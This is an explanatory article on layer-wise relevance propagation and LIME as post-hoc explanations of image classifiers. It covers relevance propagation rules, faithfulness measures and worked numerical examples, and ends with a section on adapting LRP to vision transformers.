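# Layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME as explanations of image classifiers

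## What do the two methods explain, and what must a reader know first?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME are methods for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that gives an image a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador" or "acoustic guitar". Both are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a classifier after its training, without changing it. LRP dates from 2015 and LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from 2016. Each method takes one classifier, one image and one class, and marks the parts of the image that counted for or against that class.

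For example, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave Google's Inception network a photograph of a Labrador and an acoustic guitar. The network's top three answers were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). A user cannot tell from these probabilities why the wrong guitar came first. LIME's explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, and Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was not acting unreasonably.

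### From pixels to a class score

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A neural network turns these numbers into scores for the classes through a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes the outputs (the activations) of neurons in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then puts the total through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, write the step as

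a_j = σ( Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j )

where a_i is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij the weight on its connection to neuron j, b_j the bias and σ the non-linear function. The product a_i w_ij is what neuron i contributes to neuron j. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 1, and a bias of −0.5. The inputs contribute 1, −1 and 3, the total is 2.5, and ReLU passes on 2.5. If the third input drops to zero, the total falls to −0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.

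Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every image. The activations differ from one image to the next.

Most of the classifiers in the early work on LRP and LIME are convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, the same small set of weights slides across the whole image and gives a high activation wherever the pattern it matches occurs, so the layer's output is a map of where that pattern appears. Pooling layers shrink these maps. Neurons in the lower layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in higher layers to body parts or whole objects. The last layer gives each class one number, its class score (or logit), and a final step called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as a single function from pixels to class scores.

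### What the slope of the score leaves out

Since the network is one function, software can compute its gradient, which gives a slope for every pixel. The slope is how fast the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly and all the others stayed the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, turned these slopes into a picture with a single backward pass through the network. Such pictures are the forerunners of LRP and LIME maps. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes a pixel with a steep slope as one the network is "looking at".

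A slope describes how the classifier's score would change if the image changed, but the user wants to know how the present image led to the score. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) reports large slopes on the empty street in a photograph of a scooter. The slopes are large there because painting something like a motorbike onto the street would raise the scooter score, even though the street as it stands is hardly evidence for a scooter.

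The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two pixels have values 0 and 5 and weights 3 and 1. The weights are also the slopes, so the first pixel looks more important, but the score is 0 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 5, and all of it comes from the second. Multiplying each pixel's value by its slope (gradient × input) gives the right answer here, but it can fail badly when the function is curved. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by x = 1, where the slope is only 0.034. Gradient × input is therefore also 0.034, which makes the input look almost irrelevant.

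LRP and LIME both go beyond the slope alone. Each produces an attribution map, or heatmap, the same size as the image, which scores each pixel or region by how much it counted for the class (positive) or against it (negative).

### Who made the two methods, and what each one needs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, for both neural networks and bag-of-words models. Bag-of-words models, a popular alternative at the time, summarise an image by the small local patterns that occur in it and classify the summary. Bach and colleagues wanted a human expert to be able to check a decision, and they thought a yes or no alone had limited value to someone who needs to know where in the image the evidence lies. LRP passes the class score back through the layers, giving each neuron a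 share, called its relevance, until the shares reach the pixels.

Ribeiro and colleagues had the wider aim of explaining any classifier, on text as well as images. They wanted to help users decide whether to trust a particular prediction enough to act on it, and whether to deploy a model that does well on test data. Their method, LIME, repeatedly hides parts of the image, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

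The two methods require different access to the classifier. LRP is a white-box method that needs the network's weights and the activation of every neuron for the image being explained. A user must therefore have the network itself and a version of LRP that can handle each of its layers. LIME is a black-box method, so the user only needs to be able to submit images and read the outputs. It works the same way on a neural network, a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) or a commercial service whose owner keeps the model private.

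The two methods also differ in which output they explain. Bach and colleagues ran LRP on handwritten digits from the class score, before softmax. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME for the class probability. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, with scores 2 and 1. Softmax gives the first a probability of 0.73. If some region of the image adds 1 to both scores, they become 3 and 2, and the probability is still 0.73. A method that explains the score can correctly credit that region with raising it, while a method that explains the probability correctly finds that hiding the region makes no difference.

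The user's question can also be ambiguous. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) finds no consensus on what saliency maps are for, and separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may help to tell two breeds apart but not to tell a dog from a cat. Most attribution methods address only the first kind of question, about a single class.

### The object, the evidence and the plausible picture

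Whether a map highlights the object is not a reliable test of the map, because blank pixels can also be evidence for or against a class. Bach and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 99.2%, and ran LRP on images of a "4" with an open top. LRP gave the blank pixels at the top strong positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for the class "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop.

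In this example, Bach and colleagues set white pixels to −1 and black pixels to 1 so that both could act as evidence. Had white been 0, a blank pixel would have contributed 0 to every neuron above it, and a method that distributes relevance by contribution would have assigned it none. To check that the blank pixels mattered to the network, they took images of threes and fours and turned the most relevant blank pixels black. The network's prediction for the true digit fell quickly, and the network began to mistake threes for eights.

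Those blank pixels would have counted as mistakes if judged against an outline of the digit. Photographs raise the same problem. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that if a classifier relies on the road to recognise a car, a map that highlights the road is correct, though it will score poorly against a box around the car. Different classifiers may also rely on different things for the same class. In the bag-of-words model that Bach and colleagues examined, blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane". In a neural network that Samek and colleagues examined in 2016, most of the relevance for airplanes lay inside the box around the object, while the surroundings played a much larger part for chairs and sofas.

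An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what drives the classifier's score, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several kinds of attribution map, though neither LRP nor LIME, on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, as a doctor would hope. But the methods differed widely in how much removing the highlighted regions affected the classifier.

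Explaining how a model predicts people's judgments does not necessarily explain why people make them. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained models on top of existing vision networks to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Models built on the VGG family of networks did this mainly by tracking image quality. A perfectly faithful map of such a model would show where it detects image quality, but would reveal little about what people look for when they judge authenticity.

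### Measures for comparing maps

Researchers mostly test faithfulness by altering the image. In a version they called pixel flipping, Bach and colleagues sorted the pixels by relevance, flipped them in that order from black to white or white to black, and tracked the prediction. If the map is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are flipped first, and slowly when pixels with relevance near zero are flipped first.

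Flipping has no obvious meaning in a colour photograph, so in 2015 Samek and colleagues extended the test by replacing patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average drop from the original score over all steps, counting the untouched image as step zero. A higher AOPC is better. If a score starts at 10, falls to 6, then to 4, and stays there for the last step, the drops are 0, 4, 6 and 6, and the AOPC is 4.

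Petsiuk and colleagues defined the two tests now in common use. The deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the explanation rates most important, and plots the class probability; a small area under the curve indicates a good explanation. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order; here a large area is good. Both tests must replace the missing pixels with something, and the replacement may itself affect the classifier's output. An oval patch of image on a plain background, for example, can look like a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

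The choice of replacement mattered a good deal in the breast MRI study. With black patches, a random ordering scored 0.355 on deletion and the explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished them from chance. The classifier was a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them by a mechanism called attention, so Poolpol and colleagues could also drop patches from the computation altogether. Random ordering then scored 0.512 and the best two methods 0.336. The order of those two also changed with the replacement, but the margins were too small to mean much. Elisha and colleagues, however, saw the same trends in their own tests when they tried blur, noise and other replacements. A deletion score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement used and the score of a random ordering.

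The pointing game, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), tests whether the strongest point on a map falls on the named object. A point on the object or within 15 pixels of it counts as a hit, and any other point counts as a miss. The score is the share of hits, averaged over classes. This test also needs a baseline, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on one of the paper's two collections of photographs and 27.7% on the other, more crowded one. Sarpong and Commey warn that tests like this, which compare maps with human annotations, mix plausibility with faithfulness. For example, if a classifier relies on the road to recognise a car, a map that correctly points to the road would count as a miss.

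Researchers often compare two maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, not their sizes. It is 1 if both maps rank the regions identically, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. With four regions, swapping the top two lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the maps are meant to measure the same thing, low correlation means they cannot all be right about the order of importance, but it does not show which are wrong.

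Finally, there is the matter of how steady a map is. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the map that any sufficiently small change to the image can bring about:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all images y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

where x is the original image, Φ(x) its map and r the limit on how far the image may change. Low values are desirable up to a point. A map that is the same for every image scores a perfect zero and explains nothing, so the measure makes sense only next to a test of faithfulness. It also covers just one kind of unsteadiness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) distinguishes sensitivity to the input from sensitivity to changes in the model and to the explanation method's own settings. In LIME those settings include how many altered images to try, and in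 LRP the formula for dividing up relevance.

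## How does layer-wise relevance propagation turn a score into a heatmap?

LRP treats the class score as a fixed amount to divide among the pixels. The output neuron for the chosen class starts with the whole score as its relevance, and every other output neuron starts with zero. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer down to the pixels. Each pixel in a colour image has three relevance values, one per colour channel, and the heatmap normally shows their sum. To see which pixels support a different class, the user repeats the procedure from that class's score.

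### The conservation requirement

Bach and colleagues require the total relevance to stay the same at every layer:

f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_i R_i = … = Σ_p R_p

Here f(x) is the class score, k runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer below, and p over the pixels. Conservation works through messages. The message R(i←k) is the relevance that neuron k sends down to its input i. All the messages that a neuron sends must add up to its own relevance, and that relevance is in turn the sum of the messages it received from above. Bach and colleagues proposed a formula that divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network classified the image:

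R(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where h runs over all the inputs of neuron k. An input that supplied 60% of the neuron's total gets 60% of its relevance. If an input pulled against the total, its share has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance.

This formula is one option, because Bach and colleagues define LRP by its constraints and count any procedure that meets them. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) mention two maps that add up to the score but explain nothing. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other gives all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues give a subtler example, a formula for linear classifiers that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the score, so nothing in an image could count against the answer. Conservation only checks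 that the relevance adds up to the score, while the meaning of a pixel's number depends on the propagation rule.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

h1 = x1 + x2 = 3

h2 = 2x1 − 0.5x2 = 1

score = h1 − h2 = 2

The basic rule (LRP-0) applies the message formula everywhere. At the output, h1 contributed 3 and h2 contributed −1, for a total of 2. The relevance to share out is also 2, so h1 gets 3 and h2 gets −1.

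One layer down, h1 divides its relevance of 3 in the ratio of its inputs' contributions, 1 to 2, and sends 1 to x1 and 2 to x2. The contributions to h2 were 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, totaling 1. Since h2 has a relevance of −1, it sends −2 to x1 and +1 to x2. The message to x2 is positive because x2 lowered the activation of h2, which counts against the class. In total, x1 receives 1 − 2 = −1 and x2 receives 2 + 1 = 3. These sum to 2, as conservation requires.

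These relevances correctly describe how the present score came about, but they can be poor predictions of what removing an input would do. Setting x2 to zero lowers the score from 2 to −1, a fall of 3, which matches its relevance exactly. If the same held for x1, whose relevance is −1, removing it would raise the score to 3, but the score stays at 2. Removing x1 lowers h1 to 2 and would lower h2 to −1, but the ReLU sets h2 to 0.

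A different formula would not solve this problem, because one number per input is too little to record how inputs interact. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that none of five attribution methods, including LRP with a small stabilising term (the ε rule, below), can predict the effect of removing every possible set of inputs unless the network behaves linearly.

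### When the basic rule is only gradient × input

In the network above, the slope of the score is −1 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. Multiplying each slope by its input value gives −1 and 3, the same map that LRP produces.

The match can be proved one layer at a time, starting at the output. There, relevance equals activation times the slope of the score with respect to that activation, because the slope is 1. If the same holds for a hidden neuron with an active ReLU, its activation equals the total in the denominator of the message formula, and the two cancel. Each message it sends is then the input's activation times the weight times the hidden neuron's slope. Summing the messages that arrive at an input gives that input's activation times its own slope, so the same argument applies one layer down. An inactive ReLU has zero relevance and passes on zero slope, so the two calculations agree there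 as well.

Ancona and colleagues credit two research groups with showing this in 2016, and prove a more general version. LRP with a negligible stabiliser is always the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each neuron's output to its total replaces the slope of its non-linear function. The ratio and the slope are the same for ReLU but very different for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that outputs 0.5 when its total is 0. At a total of 0.01, the sigmoid's slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. In networks with sigmoid neurons, Ancona and colleagues found that the relevance was concentrated on a few inputs and the maps stopped making sense.

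So the equivalence holds only when ReLU is the only non-linear function, the stabiliser is negligible, and the denominator includes the neuron's bias. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) starts its analysis of LRP from this result. In an ordinary ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same values as a gradient method and has the same weaknesses, even though, as Bach and colleagues stress, LRP does not use gradients to compute them.

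### What biases do to conservation

A bias adds to a neuron's total without coming from any input. If the denominator includes the bias, the messages from neuron k add up to

Σ_i R(i←k) = R_k · (1 − b_k / z_k)

where b_k is the bias and z_k the neuron's total, bias included. The bias keeps the rest. Suppose the output neuron of the small network had a bias of 1. The score would be 3, but the inputs would still receive −1 and 3, which sum to 2. The missing 1 belongs to no pixel. A negative bias has the opposite effect, and the inputs receive more than the neuron had.

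Sometimes the bias receives all the relevance. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU neuron is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The basic rule therefore gives x a relevance of zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Gradient × input fails in the same way on a flattened curve.

Bach and colleagues mention spreading the bias's share over the inputs as one remedy. Another is to leave the bias out of the denominator, as in the message formula above. That restores exact conservation, but the result no longer equals gradient × input. With the output bias of 1, the inputs would get −1.5 and 4.5.

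### Stabilising the shares: the ε rule

The basic rule produces very large messages when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, for a total of 0.1, and has a relevance of 0.1. It then sends messages of 5 and −4.9, each about fifty times the size of its own relevance. A deep network contains many such neurons, and their large opposing messages make the heatmap noisy.

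The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

R(i←k) = R_k · a_i w_ik / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k))

With ε = 1, the neuron just described sends only 0.45 and −0.45. The rule greatly reduces the relevance sent by neurons whose total is small compared with ε and barely changes the rest. Relevance is no longer fully conserved, because the stabiliser absorbs the difference.

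In the small network with ε = 1, the output neuron divides by 3 instead of 2 and sends 2 to h1 and −0.67 to h2. Then h1 divides by 4 and h2 by 2. The inputs receive about −0.17 and 1.33, which add up to 1.17, so 0.83 of the score is lost. On a large network trained on photographs, Bach and colleagues found that a small ε gave the finest-grained maps with the most negative relevance, and that raising it to 100 made the maps coarser and more positive.

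### Separating evidence for and against: the αβ and γ rules

The αβ rule prevents cancellation by handling positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i←k) = R_k · ( α · z_ik⁺ / Σ_h z_hk⁺ − β · z_ik⁻ / Σ_h z_hk⁻ )

Here z_ik = a_i w_ik is a contribution, and the plus and minus signs pick out the positive and the negative ones. For conservation, α − β must equal 1. (In 2015 Bach and colleagues wrote β with the opposite sign, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the α = 2, β = 1 of later papers.)

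With α = 2 and β = 1, the negative messages from each neuron add up to half the size of the positive ones, whatever the actual balance of negative and positive contributions. At the output of the small network, h1 would get 4 and h2 would get −2. The formula assumes that every neuron has contributions of both signs, but h1 has only positive ones. With nothing to subtract, h1 would pass on double the relevance it received.

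With α = 1 and β = 0, only positive contributions count. The output neuron passes all of its relevance of 2 to h1 and none to h2, and h1 divides it into 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2. The relevances still sum to the score and the map is clean, but it omits the negative evidence. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 would lower the score to 1.9, yet the map shows x1 as evidence for the class. This setting is also called the z⁺ rule, and Samek and colleagues note that it matches Excitation Backprop, the method from the paper that introduced the pointing game.

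Samek, Arras and colleagues also describe a gentler version, the γ rule, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. It applies the basic formula after multiplying every positive weight by 1 + γ. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. In the small network, x1 has a relevance of −0.30 at γ = 0.25 and +0.27 at γ = 1, so changing γ alone can turn x1 from evidence against the class into evidence for it.

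| Rule in the small network | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, or gradient × input | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| ε rule, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| γ rule, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 |
| αβ rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Basic rule at the output, α = 1, β = 0 below | 0 | 2 | 2 |

### Rules for the pixel layer

Hidden layers in a ReLU network receive only zero or positive inputs, but pixels can be negative after rescaling. A blank pixel with the value 0 also gets no relevance under any of the rules above. Bach and colleagues avoided this by recoding their digits, while Montavon and colleagues changed the rule.

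Their zᴮ rule measures each pixel against the least favourable value it could have had. If the pixel's weight is positive, that is the lowest permitted value l, and if the weight is negative, it is the highest permitted value h. Each pixel's share is then proportional to

x_i w_ik − l · w_ik⁺ − h · w_ik⁻

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and w⁻ the weight if it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. Suppose pixels run from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink), and a blank pixel has a weight of −1. Its ordinary contribution is 0. Under the zᴮ rule it becomes 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, since ink at that spot would have lowered the neuron's total by 1.

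For inputs without a fixed range, Montavon and colleagues offer the w² rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values. A flat rule instead gives every input of a neuron an equal share, so the heatmap shows which image patch covered by a neuron mattered, without any detail inside the patch.

### Why practitioners combine rules in a composite

A composite uses different rules at different depths, and Samek and colleagues explain why in their chapter. The basic rule closely follows the gradient, which in a deep network changes sharply between almost identical images (the "shattered gradients" problem), so the rule is suitable only for simple functions such as the very top of a network. The ε rule suits the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. For the convolutional layers further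 down, Samek and colleagues prefer the γ or αβ rule, because the many successive layers make the effect of each pixel difficult to isolate. These rules favour positive contributions and give smoother regions of relevance. The zᴮ rule then assigns relevance to the pixels.

Other layers need their own treatment. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several activations, so all the relevance goes to that input. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so the standard rules apply. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, is merged into the neighbouring layer before LRP begins. Some older networks also divide each activation by a quantity that depends on its neighbours. The standard rules do not cover that step, so Binder, Montavon and colleagues derived a linear approximation for it in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016).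 The attention layers of vision transformers also need special rules.

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used a composite in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, where they trained a convolutional network to recognise tumours in small patches of stained tissue. They applied the ε rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and set α = 1, β = 0 in the convolutional layers. The last row of the table above applies the same idea to a small network. The basic rule at the output sends −1 to h2, and the positive-only rule in the layer below passes all of it to x1, so some negative evidence survives.

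The evidence for this recipe is mixed. Binder and colleagues compared settings on 5,000 images from each of two collections, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and MIT Places (scenes), by replacing the most relevant pixels with random colours and tracking the score. With their own treatment of the normalisation layers, the order from best to worst was the same on both: ε = 1, ε = 0.01, ε = 100, α = 2 with β = 1, and α = 1 with β = 0. The setting that many composites use for most of their layers did worst, so a smoother map is not necessarily more faithful. However, they tested single rules, not composites, and a test that alters one pixel at a time may favour fine-grained maps.

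A composite is not always the best choice. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues used α = 1, β = 0 for the whole image side of a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, because an earlier quantitative comparison had found it better than a composite. They recommend the same setting as a first try on any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no constant to tune. Where an objective measure of quality exists, they suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best. Without such a measure, users can easily end up choosing the rule whose heatmaps look right to them, which selects for plausibility.

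### Deep Taylor decomposition as a justification

In 2015 Bach and colleagues left open whether there was an analytical reason to divide relevance in proportion to contributions. Montavon and colleagues answered with deep Taylor decomposition.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by starting with its value at a reference point and adding a term for each input. Each term is the function's slope with respect to that input at the reference point, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual value and its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point (a "root point"), the added terms alone approximate the function's value, and each can serve as its input's relevance. For a classifier that detects buildings, a good root point would be the original photograph with only the building blurred out.

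Searching for a root point of a whole network is slow and may fail. The nearest root may also look the same as the original image to a person, in which case the difference between the two explains nothing. Montavon and colleagues therefore apply the expansion to one neuron at a time, assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a constant. A root point is then any set of inputs at which the neuron just switches off, and simple algebra is enough to find one.

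The neuron h2 = 2x1 − 0.5x2, which equals 1 at the inputs (1, 2), shows how this produces the rules. Suppose it has a relevance of 1 to distribute between its two inputs. Each input's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its value at the root point.

| How to reach a root point | Root point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs together | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 | Basic |
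| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 0 | α = 1, β = 0 |
| Take the shortest path | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 | w² |

The ε rule also corresponds to a choice of reference point. With ε = 1, that point is halfway to zero, at (0.5, 1). The neuron still outputs 0.5 there, which is the relevance that the stabiliser absorbs. The zᴮ rule comes from searching for a reference point within the permitted range of pixel values.

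Each rule assumes a reference point with which it compares the present input. The basic rule's reference point is a state in which everything is zero, which is far from any real image. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues attribute the rule's noise to this distance and say that the ε and γ rules use reference points closer to the data.

For the derivation, Montavon and colleagues require biases of zero or below, because a neuron with a positive bias may have no root point. Ready-made networks do have positive biases, so in those networks they treat each positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance. They also approximate the multiplier in a neuron's relevance as constant, arguing that it depends only weakly on the neuron's inputs. Their argument for this in deep networks assumes that every layer above already uses the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

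The deep Taylor experiments mostly confirm the algebra. In one, a network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The deep Taylor maps summed to the output and contained no negative values, as the rules guarantee by design, while an expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the relevance. On photographs, the maps covered whole objects, including both frogs in a picture of two, which tests whether the maps look plausible.

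Ancona and colleagues object to requiring all relevance to be positive, because this assumes that an image contains no evidence against the class. In their tests, removing pixels with negative attributions from an image of a digit raised the score, which showed that the image did contain such evidence. Methods that allow negative values could identify it correctly, at least in simple networks. In Inception V3, a large network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods they tried were poor at predicting the sign.

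The later chapter by Samek and colleagues partly answers the objection. It extends deep Taylor decomposition to the basic, ε and γ rules, all of which can give negative relevance, but among the αβ rules it still covers only α = 1, β = 0. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives a different foundation for the whole αβ family. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players trace routes from the output towards the inputs, and the turn passes to the other player when a route crosses a negative weight. An input's relevance is the score times the difference between the weights of the routes that reach it on each player's turn. The paper proves that one equilibrium of this game reproduces the αβ rule exactly in ReLU networks. This establishes what the rule computes, but does not guarantee that the resulting heatmaps are faithful.

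A further difficulty is that each rule in the table has a root point that justifies it, so the theory alone does not determine which rule to use. The choice depends on extra principles, such as staying close to the data or within the permitted range of inputs. These principles are reasonable but can conflict. For example, the shortest path leads to the nearest root point, but that point can have negative activations, which a ReLU never produces. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by one of the groups that developed the method, says that LRP has a theoretical justification in Taylor decomposition. That is a fair description of where several rules come from, but it does not show that any particular heatmap is correct.

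### The first test, on handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues tested the basic rule in 2015 with pixel flipping on MNIST digits. Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 ReLU neurons each and reached 99.2% accuracy. They trained it on digits shifted by up to four pixels, with random noise on 10% of the pixels, so that it would learn shapes instead of positions. They left out the stabiliser because it leaks relevance.

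The main results came from 1,011 threes and 983 fours. The prediction for the true digit fell sharply when Bach and colleagues flipped the most relevant pixels first, whether inked or blank, and very slowly when they began with the pixels whose relevance was closest to zero. The average over all ten digits showed the same contrast.

They also tested negative relevance by computing the map for a wrong class and flipping the pixels that counted most strongly against it. This turned threes into eights partway through. Fours were harder to turn into nines. Flipping produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for "9" rose only moderately.

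These results are good evidence that the maps ranked pixels sensibly for this network, but weaker evidence for LRP in particular. All the hidden neurons were ReLUs, the rule had no stabiliser, and its denominator included the bias, so by the result of Ancona and colleagues the maps were identical to gradient × input. That older method would have given the same results, and Bach and colleagues did not compare LRP with any other method.

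The coding of the pixels also helped. With white as −1 and black as 1, flipping a pixel changes its value x by −2x. The predicted change in the score is the slope times −2x, which is minus twice the pixel's relevance. Flipping is therefore the change whose effect these maps predict best, at least for the first few flips. Bach and colleagues acknowledged a mild bias in favour of their method, but they attributed it to digits being an easy problem, on which a classifier and a person are likely to rely on similar shapes.

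Binder and colleagues ran a similar test on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, replacing pixels with random colours instead of flipping them. Replacing the most relevant pixels first again lowered the score faster than replacing pixels in random order or starting with the least relevant. The ε rule with ε = 0.01 did much better than the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1. The average area under the falling score was 35.5 for the ε rule and 53.8 for the αβ rule, where lower is better.

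## How does relevance propagation work in vision transformers?

The rules described so far assume that each neuron sums its inputs using the same weights for every image. Vision transformers rely on attention, which computes new weights from each image, so LRP needs extra rules for them.

ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. An extra "class token" gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the network computes the class scores from its final value.

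To update a token, attention computes a query from that token, and a key and a value from every token. Multiplying the query by a key gives a match score. Softmax turns the match scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

y = Σ_i p_i v_i

where p_i is the attention weight of token i and v_i is its value. Both depend on the image.

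### Why relevance no longer adds up

Suppose a token draws on two patches, and each value is a single number. The match scores are 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the values are 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5. If this output is the class score, its relevance is also 5.

Gradient × input equals the basic rule in a ReLU network, but in this attention example it assigns a total relevance of 3.35 instead of 5. Through the values, it gives the first patch 3 and the second patch 2, which add up to the correct total. However, the gradient also runs through the attention weights. Raising the first match score would shift weight from the patch with value 8 to the patch with value 4, lowering the output. The slope is −0.75, and multiplying it by the score of 1.1 gives −0.825. Because the match score is a product of the query and the key, each receives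 that full amount, which reduces the total by 1.65.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived the general result that, under gradient × input, the error in an attention layer is proportional to the covariance between the match scores and the token contents. The error is zero only if the two are unrelated, which is unlikely because the network computes the match scores from those same tokens.

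Layer normalisation causes a worse failure. It subtracts the mean of the numbers in a token and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on all the inputs. For example, the inputs 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. Doubling the inputs to 6 and 2 gives 1 and −1 again. Since scaling the whole input has no effect, the relevances given by gradient × input must add up to zero. The layer actually adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, so about a millionth of the relevance remains. Individual inputs can still have large relevances, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

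### Conservative propagation: hold the weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants once the network has classified the image. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum, so the basic rule applies. In the example, the patches receive relevance of 3 and 2 through their values, and the query and key receive none.

They treat layer normalisation the same way, by holding the standard deviation fixed. For inputs 3 and 1, the standard deviation is 1, so the first output is half the first input minus half the second, or 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. If that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs get relevances of 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1.

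The method needs very little code. A programmer marks the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so that no gradient flows through them, and then runs gradient × input. This takes no longer than plain gradient × input.

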